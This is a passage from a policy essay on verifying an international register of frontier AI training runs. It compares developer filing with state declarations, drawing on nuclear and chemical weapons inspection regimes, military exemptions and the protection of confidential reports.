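The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA some of these advantages in peacetime. A state that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material, including:

- the use of each building on a nuclear site;
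- nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material;
- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts;
- uranium mines;
- exports of specialised equipment;
- plans for the next ten years of nuclear fuel development.

Nuclear inspectors can usually visit a declared site or another relevant place at 24 hours' notice. Once on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice or less. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which are difficult to remove completely.

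South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, the government reported that scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000, and said they had done so without its knowledge. So a broader duty to declare can make a government look harder at its own institutions. It works less well against a government that knows about the work and wants to hide it. Governments can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021.

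The equivalent for AI would be declaring chip purchases, data centres under construction and every hall on a large site, including those said to contain no AI chips. A register limited to training runs would have the same gap as the safeguards in Iraq.

### Syria's declaration, thirteen years on

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. Its original declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites (Al-Bab, 2025). Bashar al-Assad's government then amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, as Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reported. Some amendments may have corrected honest mistakes, but so many suggest that the government admitted things only when it had to.

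OPCW (2024) described large amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might not have declared, and others that it had declared but whose fate inspectors could not verify. If a government says it destroyed something before inspectors arrived, they can check the claim only through documents, residues and witnesses. The same would be true if a developer claimed to have abandoned a run and deleted the model.

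The inspectors made faster progress after Assad fell in December 2024, because the new government wanted them to succeed. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), published in May, gives the scale of what remained:

- Inspectors had resolved 7 of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014.
- Besides the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme.
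- Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025. At that pace, the rest would take over four years.
- At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared after Syria reported the location, and the army was investigating.

That same month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW's council voted in July to restore the rights Syria had lost in 2021 (Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)).

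Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified in August that they had been destroyed. According to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November that this was its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. She also said that inspectors had found suspected production equipment early that month and that the two sides had agreed to work faster. Ibrahim writes for Syria's state news agency, but Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) had confirmed the destruction in September.

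The treaty, the declaration and the inspectors' legal powers were much the same before and after December 2024, but the government's attitude had changed, and that mattered more than the reporting channel.

### Who lets the inspectors in

An inspector who wants to enter a data centre needs the cooperation of the operator, who controls access to the building, and of the host state, which controls the border and the police. A developer that files directly can invite the agency to its offices, but it cannot issue visas, clear measuring equipment through customs, protect inspectors from prosecution for what they copy, or force an unwilling landlord to open a building.

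OPCW (2025) says the inspected state is responsible for safe access to suspected sites. In Syria this includes clearing mines and unexploded bombs, which had killed or injured more than 900 people in the six months after Assad fell. Data centres are rarely so dangerous, but some of the largest planned sites are in the Gulf, where an agency might also have to withdraw its staff during a conflict.

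Employees may say less about a hidden run if a ministry official is listening. An agency could ask for private interviews or, under direct filing, put its questions in writing, but a government could still intimidate witnesses afterwards.

Challenge inspections are meant for cases in which the inspected state would rather refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they work as follows:

1. A member state names a site, explains its suspicion and asks the OPCW for an inspection.
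2. The inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes it down within 12 hours.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
4. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. The inspectors can then watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.
5. It must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. It may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.
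6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

The time from notice to entry can therefore be 120 hours. That is often too little time to remove every trace of a chemical, but a data centre's operator can stop a training run and start innocent work within minutes. Watching the gates would not help much either, because the operator could send a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, elsewhere in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An AI treaty would need to secure the evidence beforehand, for example by having operators deposit sealed copies of their usage records outside the data centre every day.

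Only a state can request a challenge inspection under the convention, and none did so in its first 27 years. The secretariat also cannot open its own investigation into alleged uses of chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). If an AI agency worked this way, its staff could notice an impossible figure in a developer's filing and still have to wait for a government willing to accuse another.

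The IAEA's head can ask for a special inspection without a request from another state, but the state to be inspected can refuse. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had found that the declaration was false but could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

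### AI checks and whose help they need

Inspectors could use three kinds of checks on training runs, depending on who holds the evidence. The table follows Scher and Thiergart and MIRI's later summary, with commercial and energy records added.

| Whose help | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Logs, code, saved copies of the model | Size, dates and content of a declared run | The developer can withhold or alter them |
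| The developer | Repeating part of the run | Whether the logs are genuine | Both sides must trust the computers used |
| The data centre's operator | Chip counts, serial numbers, cameras | How much computation was possible | Says little about what the chips did |
| The data centre's operator | Rental records, electricity use, network traffic | Who used the chips, when and how heavily | Training can be hard to tell from other work |
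| Neither | Satellite images | New buildings, cooling and power supply | Misses chips in ordinary buildings |
| Neither | Chip makers' sales and shipping records | Where large numbers of chips went | Smuggling and resale |
| Neither | Whistleblowers | Hidden runs and false figures | Depends on someone's courage |

Evidence in the last group still depends on someone's cooperation. Chip makers have to share their records, and whistleblowers need a safe way to contact the agency. But the developer under suspicion cannot block this evidence, so it is the best kind for detecting omissions.

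Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could record the chips at the factory and track them from there. Scher and Thiergart think even groups of around 5,000 chips may need monitoring, because developers can split a run among several sites.

Future chips could help by reporting their own location. A server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light (300,000 km per second), so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer and leave that computer where the chip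 was supposed to be.

A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and destroy the chip if someone opened the casing. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In its March 2026 summary, MIRI still treated tamper-proof chips as a research subject and said that existing protections were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker. Physical inspections, by contrast, could start almost immediately.

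Some checks are more reliable when developers and operators both cooperate. Electricity use alone is a poor guide to what a chip is doing. But if a developer lets inspectors run samples of its normal work, they can learn what that work looks like from outside and monitor it later without seeing the code. An agency with direct access to developers could arrange this more easily, although it would still need the operator's meters.

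Dual reporting would therefore probably give the most accurate record, especially if the agency also bought or collected outside evidence. If a treaty allowed only one channel, direct filing would probably produce better figures for the runs in the register. State declarations would be better at revealing a run that a developer had hidden from everyone, but only if the government inspected its data centres and wanted the run to be known.

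### How to find out which channel is more accurate

The shipping data could support a better test than the published comparison. Some ships sail almost entirely between European ports, so both systems should cover nearly the same voyages. Researchers could select the ships whose reported distances match within 1%, without discarding outliers, and compare both fuel figures with the delivery notes that ships must keep for the fuel they take on. This would show which system lets more errors through, but it would require some archive work and the IMO's permission to use confidential records.

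A trial with AI developers would be more direct. An independent team would install sealed meters for electricity and chip use at each participating data centre and keep the readings secret until the trial ended. Developers would report every run to a trial agency, and governments would separately declare the same runs from their own evidence. The organisers would check each set of reports against the meter readings and count missing runs, wrong figures and days of delay.

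The trial would need a low compute threshold to include enough runs. It would have to cover about 140 runs to distinguish reliably between a channel that misses 5% of them and one that misses 15%. (This assumes that the two channels' omissions are independent, and uses the conventional 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference.) That would take more than two years at 60 frontier runs a year, but a trial that included all runs above 10^24 FLOP should finish sooner.

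Volunteers who know their computers are metered will mostly report honestly, so the organisers should also test deliberate concealment. They could secretly ask some developers to hide a run and some ministries to remove one from their declaration, and reward those who escape detection. If the agency found most of the runs hidden by developers but few of those hidden by ministries, the treaty's members should fund chip tracking and whistleblower protection before a second set of reports.

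## Training runs by governments and armed forces

A duty to file that applies only to companies misses training runs carried out by governments themselves. A duty on states covers these runs, but the agency then relies on a government to reveal its own secrets. Dual reporting adds little here, because both reports come from the same government. A ministry that leaves a company's run out of its declaration risks the company's engineers telling the agency, but when the government trains the model itself, everyone who knows about the run works for the government.

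Some government computers are large enough for a reportable run. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, it would perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The laboratory bought it mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of it, Solstice would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Its sponsors said scientists would use it to train large models for open research, so a government run need not be secret or military.

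### Who would report four kinds of run

| Run | Under direct filing | Under state declarations |
|---|---|---|
| A government run on government computers | Nobody, unless the law treats ministries and state laboratories as developers | The state, about itself |
| A company run under a defence contract | The company, unless secrecy law forbids it | The state, from its own contract records |
| A military adaptation of a commercial model | The company if it does the training, otherwise nobody | The state, if the adaptation is large enough to count |
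| A commercial run whose model the military later uses | The company, probably before anyone plans the military use | The state, from the company's filing |

The line between government and company runs is less clear than the table suggests. A private company manages Livermore under a contract with the Department of Energy, but the government owns the computer and the secrets. American rules on chemical weapons apply by facility. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, they require information from all facilities except those of the Defense and Energy Departments and of other agencies that opt out. The United States must still submit any declarations the convention requires for those facilities to the OPCW, so the departments have to report by another route within the government. A law on training runs that copied only the rules for companies would not cover Livermore.

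In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for prototypes with national security uses. These contracts probably pay for adapting models and building software rather than frontier training. At €2 per chip-hour, a 100-day run on 50,000 chips costs €240 million, more than the maximum value of any of these contracts. A later contract could be large enough to fund such a run, and the work could be classified. An employee who described the run to foreign officials might then go to prison, so the developer could file a report only if the law allowed it.

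If the developer did the classified work in its ordinary data centre and said nothing about it, the agency would find millions of unexplained chip-hours there and might suspect a hidden commercial run. The developer would need a lawful way to state how many chip-hours it had spent on government work, and the government would have to confirm the figure.

Adapted versions of existing models are harder to count. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that handle classified information. A US defence official said in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train models on classified data. Such training usually takes far less computation than the original run. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than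 a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be almost 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Few military adaptations would come close, so a register with this rule would list the original model but omit most versions that armed forces had trained on their own intelligence reports.

Later military use does not change who reports the original run. In December 2025, the Pentagon made Google's Gemini available to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. In Chinese procurement notices from the same year, military units sought systems based on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, so DeepSeek may not know about such uses. The run should stay in the register whoever uses the model afterwards, and a developer should not be able to withdraw an entry by signing a defence contract.

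### Military activity under existing agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to armies as well as companies. States that had chemical weapons had to declare them and the plants that made them. A state may still make small quantities of the most dangerous chemicals to test gas masks and antidotes, but it must declare the laboratory and admit inspectors, and it may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. It must also tell the OPCW each year about its programmes to protect against chemical weapons. Other states can request a challenge inspection at a military base.

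The United States nevertheless added its own exemption. Its 1998 implementation act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not grant. Even if an AI treaty contained no military exemptions, states could add them in national legislation.

Nuclear safeguards have an exemption in the text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but not to use nuclear fuel in submarines. The negotiators of the IAEA's model agreement therefore worked from a note by the agency's head that allowed for material outside safeguards, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The result was paragraph 14 of IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that wants to use the exemption has to:

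- tell the agency about the activity and make clear that the material will not go into nuclear weapons;
- show that the use does not break an earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes;
- agree with the agency, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
- keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.

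Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It cannot approve or reject the military activity or ask for classified information about it.

Carlson (2021), in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use*, argues that a state and the IAEA could agree on more than this minimum. None of the governing documents rules out extra checks, and the negotiators wanted to keep the exemption as narrow as possible to prevent anyone from using it to divert material to weapons. Carlson thinks the IAEA's board should refuse a minimal arrangement if a state insists on it and the agency can show that it is inadequate.

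When Carlson wrote, almost 50 years after the clause was published, no state had used it, and governments still dispute how it should work. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain made the question urgent. According to a circular distributed by the IAEA, China held a workshop on the plan in Vienna in April 2025, attended by more than 80 people, including representatives of 33 IAEA members. China also wanted governments to hold talks on the subject. An AI treaty should settle the terms of any exemption before a state first needs it, because once one does, the other parties will be judging that state as well as the clause.

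Article 84 of the European Union's Euratom treaty forbids discrimination in safeguards based on a material's intended use, so a plan to use ordinary uranium for defence does not exempt it. Defence material is exempt only while it is being specially processed for defence, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

The European Commission's 2025 regulation has further rules for France, the only Euratom member with nuclear weapons. It exempts installations and material that France has assigned to defence. France and the Commission agree on special procedures for those it might assign later. If a plant handles civil and defence material at different times, its operator must declare the plant's technical characteristics in full, but if it handles both at once, the operator may leave out details for reasons of national security. The civil material in both kinds of plant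 stays under ordinary accounting. A data centre with some classified customers could follow the same rule, so that one military contract would not remove the whole building from the register.

The EU's AI Act exempts more. It does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption applies to both public and private bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, so it covers contractors too. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still subject to the Act, because its use is not exclusively military.

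The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence entirely. A party may also choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but these must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Neither the AI Act nor the convention requires a government to say how much computation it has exempted, so on this point both give other countries less information than the nuclear exemption does.

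By contrast, Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers a state's own runs as well as those of companies, so it applies to armies, ministries and their contractors. The treaty allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the head of the technical body considers safe, but it does not mention military work. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

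Under the draft's approval procedure, an American military laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's agreement before training a model with 10^23 FLOP, and a French military laboratory would need the agreement of both an American and a Chinese inspector. To protect classified training data, the draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but an inspector would still remember what the data were about.

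### Would an exemption make the register meaningless?

The main argument against an exemption is that governments could apply it to almost any run. The same model can plan supply convoys and answer customers' emails, so a run's purpose is largely whatever the government says it is. A developer that wanted to avoid the register could ask for a small defence contract. One exempt data centre with 50,000 chips could perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for six runs of 10^26. Rival governments that saw the building on satellite images would have to assume it was being used to train the most dangerous models it could, and might exempt a data centre of their own. The register would then mainly list runs that governments were willing to disclose.

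European experience supports the concern about labels. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes how hard it is in practice to separate national security from public security. The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, says the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred. He notes that some European companies develop military AI and also sell to the police.

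Defenders of an exemption reply that it would leave gaps in the register, but that the major powers would not join without it. Scher and colleagues themselves expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests. The analyst Anton Leicht, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), objects more broadly that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic necessity. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign even a nonbinding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

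Navies have been just as protective of their reactors. Rauf (2023) writes that no navy that uses highly enriched uranium wants inspectors within ten kilometres of its nuclear fleet. The IAEA's board had a fractious discussion of naval fuel in November 2021 and did not set up a consultation on how to safeguard it.

Governments resist allowing inspections of military technology or making promises about it, but they have sometimes agreed to declare weapons they were keeping. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many long-range missiles and bombers they had and where the weapons were. As Scher and colleagues note, the two governments exchanged site diagrams and coordinates under a classified side agreement, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

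START I is also a possible model for how states could declare military runs. Each government gave the information to one rival and received the same kind in return, so neither had to trust an international secretariat with it. The United States and China might likewise exchange figures on military computing directly and tell the agency only that they had done so. Other countries would learn little from this, but they would still have the agency's record of civilian runs.

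### Declaring size and place without purpose

A limited declaration could give the agency the physical facts about military computing and leave out what the computers are for. For each exempt site, the state would report:

- the location;
- the number and type of chips, updated every quarter;
- the total chip-hours spent on training during the quarter, rounded to hide the length of individual runs.

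A state would not have to describe the model, the data, the tests or the military purpose. This resembles paragraph 14 of the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), under which the agency learns the quantity and composition of a submarine's nuclear fuel but not what the submarine does.

If a state declared that a site had used 120 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, other countries could calculate that the site had performed at most 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. They could not tell whether it had trained one very large model or 40 small ones. A treaty that limited the size of individual runs would need more detail, but one meant to prevent surprises about total capacity might not.

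The location is the most sensitive item. Declaring the location of a site with 50,000 chips may not matter much, since satellites can probably find it anyway, but declaring a bunker with 2,000 chips could reveal a site that satellites might miss. The treaty could let states declare the combined total for sites that small without giving their locations.

The agency could check the number of exempt chips by subtraction:

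missing chips = chips delivered − chips retired − chips at civilian sites − declared military chips

Suppose manufacturers have delivered a million H100s to a country. Inspectors count 930,000 at civilian sites, and the government declares 50,000 in military use and proves it destroyed 10,000. The remaining 10,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in 289 days at 40% of their peak, so inspectors would have reason to ask where they are. This method requires complete delivery records, so it would work poorly for chips made in China unless inspectors could also count them at Chinese factories.

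A state could still make a false declaration and hide chips bought through intermediaries. Scher and colleagues note that a government could also sabotage its own search for undeclared chips, which is one reason their draft includes foreign intelligence and challenge inspections.

The treaty could also limit how much computing a state may exempt, as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. If the limit were 5,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Other countries would have more time to notice the site, and the model might be outdated before it was finished. But the US government's El Capitan supercomputer alone has almost nine times as many chips of similar speed. The United States would have to declare part of its computing in full or persuade the other parties to accept a much higher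 limit.

Finally, the treaty needs a rule for models that leave the exempt site. Nuclear material comes back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use, and the treaty could likewise require a full report before anyone sold a military model commercially. This would be harder to enforce because a model, unlike the uranium in a submarine, can be copied while the original stays in place. A developer selling a copy would have to prove where the model came from, for example by showing the report on the training run that produced it. Without such a report, the agency would know that the model came from an exempt site or a hidden run.

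Only governments can decide which facts about a secret site to release, so limited declarations would have to come from them. Even a treaty that required every company to file directly would therefore need a separate state declaration for military computing. Contractors working in ordinary data centres could file their chip-hours directly and mark them as government work, which would let the agency compare their figures with the state's total.

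## Protecting trade secrets held by an international registry

A limited declaration can keep military secrets out of a register, but companies that file ordinary reports also have something to lose. Under OPCW guidance, officials judge how sensitive an item is by the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone else. For a training run, these criteria suggest roughly the following order, from least to most sensitive:

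| Item | Value to a rival company | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Show when to expect a release | Show when an attack would do most damage |
| Site | Little, apart from clues about costs | A target for sabotage or spying |
| Number and type of chips | Show scale and cost | Show how well export controls work |
| Total FLOP | Indicates the model's likely ability | Indicates the model's likely ability |
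| Data sources | Show which data to buy or collect | Show where to plant corrupted data |
| Training code | Contains methods that took years of research | Helps it catch up with fewer chips |
| Model weights (the parameters after training) | The finished product | The finished product, which it can adapt for military use |

Which details are most sensitive depends on who obtains them. A saboteur would rather know where a training run takes place than how much compute it uses, while a competitor can often find the site on satellite images. Sensitivity also changes over time, since a planned release date is worthless to rivals once the model is out.

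Information can be sensitive for reasons unrelated to competition. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data sources would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. In *AI Model Registries*, a proposal for national registers of frontier models, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) warn that test results could help criminals misuse a model. They also count the names of people with access to the model as hazardous information.

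Someone who stole the weights from a €240 million training run would get the trained model without paying for it. A rival that learned from the code how to halve the computation would save €120 million on a run of that size. The first four items are worth much less, and a basic register needs only those, so the agency can avoid the risk of losing code, data or weights by never receiving them.

Withholding just one of the first four items achieves little. If a rival knows that a developer used 50,000 H100 chips for 100 days, it can estimate the total compute at 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

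### How the reporting route changes the risk

A central register is an attractive target because one successful attack exposes every developer's plans. Direct filing creates one such register. State declarations add a copy at each national authority, and dual reporting can add another in the host state.

Suppose each office holding a report has a 2% chance of having it stolen within a year, independently of the others. The chance of a theft from at least one of n offices is then 1 − 0.98^n. This is 2% if only the agency holds the report, 4% if one national authority also holds it, and 6% if a host state does too. If the agency also sent the report to 30 member governments, 31 offices would hold it and the chance would rise to 47%.

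The number of governments that receive the reports therefore matters more than whether companies or states file them. A theft from a national authority would do less damage than one from the international agency, because the authority holds only its own country's reports. National authorities may hold copies even under direct filing, since many governments will want the same information for their own regulation. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose could avoid a central store, but it would not produce an international record of runs.

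### The chemical weapons rules

The most detailed working rules are in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They work as follows:

1. The organisation asks only for the minimum information it needs.
2. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general thinks its disclosure could cause damage. Staff label it Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected.
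3. The organisation stores the information securely, as far as possible in a form that does not identify the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one plant can stay there under lock and key.
4. Employees see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and each job description specifies their access. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about it.
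5. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Inspectors may not record things they notice by chance that have nothing to do with compliance.
6. The director-general investigates if there are sufficient signs of a breach or a state alleges one. Penalties include disciplinary measures and, in serious cases, the loss of the employee's legal immunity.
7. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation.

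Most of this could apply to training runs almost unchanged, but two provisions would worry developers. First, the organisation routinely passes states' declarations on to the other member states so that they can check that everyone is complying. The recipients must respect the confidentiality label, but their computers could be hacked and their intelligence agencies could exploit the information. Second, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a developer whose plans they leaked could not claim compensation from it.

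We can learn little from the commission's record about how safe the information is. By May 2016, nineteen years after its creation, nobody had asked it to resolve a dispute (OPCW, 2016). In 2024 its members were practising conciliation and arbitration on a mock case, according to *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024). A company may never notice that someone has copied its secrets, or may be unable to prove where the thief got them. It would also need its government to take up the case.

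### The nuclear and European rules

The IAEA shares less with its members. Its model agreement requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except to give its governing board and responsible staff specific information they need (IAEA). It can publish summaries if the board and the states concerned agree.

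This arrangement limits the number of copies, but other countries have to trust the agency's conclusions because they cannot examine the reports themselves. For AI, the United States and China would probably each insist on seeing more than a conclusion about the other. Smaller countries might accept the IAEA's approach, especially if it also prevented the two largest powers from seeing their developers' reports.

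Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An employee could therefore expose a false filing without automatically breaking trade secrets law.

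Under the Act, different groups also receive different information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how authorities receive the more sensitive material in confidence, companies that build on a model receive the information they need to do so, and the public receives a summary of the training content. An international registry could similarly vary what it discloses to its own staff, member governments and the public.

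Unlike the OPCW, the EU can be liable for damage that its institutions cause. That does not guarantee compensation, as Holcim found when it sued over its stolen emission allowances. A treaty could go further and set up a fund that pays the developer a fixed sum if a report leaks from the agency, without requiring proof of how much the leak cost.

### Known breaches

Employees caused the best-documented breach at the OPCW. In May 2019, a website published an internal assessment of gas cylinders found after the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how the inspector who wrote it had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and sent them drafts from a private email account. A second inspector had discussed secret details of the case with staff after leaving the OPCW.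 Investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

The OPCW responded by giving staff more training, having them declare each year that they understood their duties, and reviewing its rules. It could do little to the two inspectors, who no longer worked there. An international employment tribunal later awarded one of them €20,000 in damages, against the €350,000 he had asked for, because the organisation had not followed due process, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026). The leaked files concerned an attack rather than a company's secrets, but an agency for AI would have the same difficulty punishing former employees. Its members should make such leaks a crime under national law.

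Governments also try to break in. In April 2018, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to get into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. Al-Bab reports that Russia's foreign minister read from a confidential laboratory report the next day and drew the wrong conclusion, because the substance he mentioned came from a control sample. A leaked FLOP figure could similarly mislead people if it left out the later training stages.

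The IAEA told its members in a May 2025 report that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous. The report was also confidential, but Reuters had seen a copy, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. A developer that learned an AI agency's questions in advance could prepare false logs to match its answers. The AI agency should therefore protect its inspection plans at least as carefully as companies' reports.

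Two thefts from regulators show what attackers can do with business information. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished earnings announcements from the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders made at least $4.1 million from them. In December 2020, hackers took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some of them appeared online a few weeks later, altered by the hackers. Traders would also pay to learn the planned dates of a frontier training run early.

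### The biological weapons protocol

Fears about trade secrets have already contributed to the failure of one inspection treaty, a proposed protocol to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Convention has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants and admit international visitors. The draft would have created an organisation required to take precautions to protect confidential information, and member states would have had to give special handling to information they received from it.

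The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had opposed routine visits because a competitor could learn a great deal from a production strain or its growth conditions. AI developers face a similar risk, since a model can be carried away on a few hard drives as a microbe can on a swab.

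In the 1990s, several governments, including those of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, held trial inspections at biological plants to test whether inspections would expose trade secrets. They reported that operators could generally protect their secrets by, for example, covering equipment, keeping inspectors out of certain rooms, and showing documents without letting anyone copy them. The results were encouraging, but the trials were an easy test because the plants had volunteered and none of the inspectors was trying to steal secrets.

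Better confidentiality rules alone would probably not have saved the protocol, because the United States had other objections. But only four years earlier, the United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had similar rules and much more intrusive inspections. One important difference was that American chemical companies had helped shape that treaty and lobbied for its ratification. Governments negotiating an AI treaty should therefore run trial filings with the leading developers before the text is final, and have a team try to steal the reports during the trials.

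### Reading on site without taking copies

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for on-site reading, in which documents stay on the developer's premises, so the agency cannot lose them. This protects large files well, because nobody can memorise a trillion parameters, but it is less effective for ideas, since an expert may need only a few minutes to understand and remember a new training method.

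Under this method, the agency also cannot compare two developers' code side by side, repeat part of the run on its own computers, or re-examine the material later without returning to the site.

The draft is less strict about protecting the most valuable item, the model itself. A state must give the technical body saved copies on request, including the final version. Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to an annex, which could require inspectors to test the model at the developer's site instead of receiving copies.

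The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so a French or Korean developer would have to accept that its largest competitors' home governments knew its plans. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider this risk acceptable to prevent superintelligence. Countries that want only a register may not accept it.

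### Reporting in bands

A developer could report that its run used between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP and began in the first quarter of the year. Rivals would find it harder to estimate its costs or guess the release date, while the agency could still tell that the run exceeded a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

However, the agency could no longer find small discrepancies. If a developer reported 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the host state's figures implied 1.7 × 10^26, both would fall in the same band and the agency would not see the difference. Approximate dates would also prevent it from comparing a run with daily electricity records.

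It would be better to give the agency exact figures and member governments only ranges. That would keep the exact figures from other governments, but they could still be stolen from the agency. McKernon and colleagues suggest a public search page that shows only whether a model is registered. The page should not list a model before its release, because the entry would reveal that the model exists.

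### Cryptographic commitments

A developer can also commit to a figure in advance without revealing it by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can practically recover the file from the string or find a different file that gives the same string.

Suppose a developer writes "1.70 × 10^26 FLOP" in a file, adds a long random number, and sends the agency only the hash of the file. If a dispute arises six months later, the developer hands over the file and the agency computes its hash. If this matches the hash it received earlier, the agency knows that the developer has not changed the figure.

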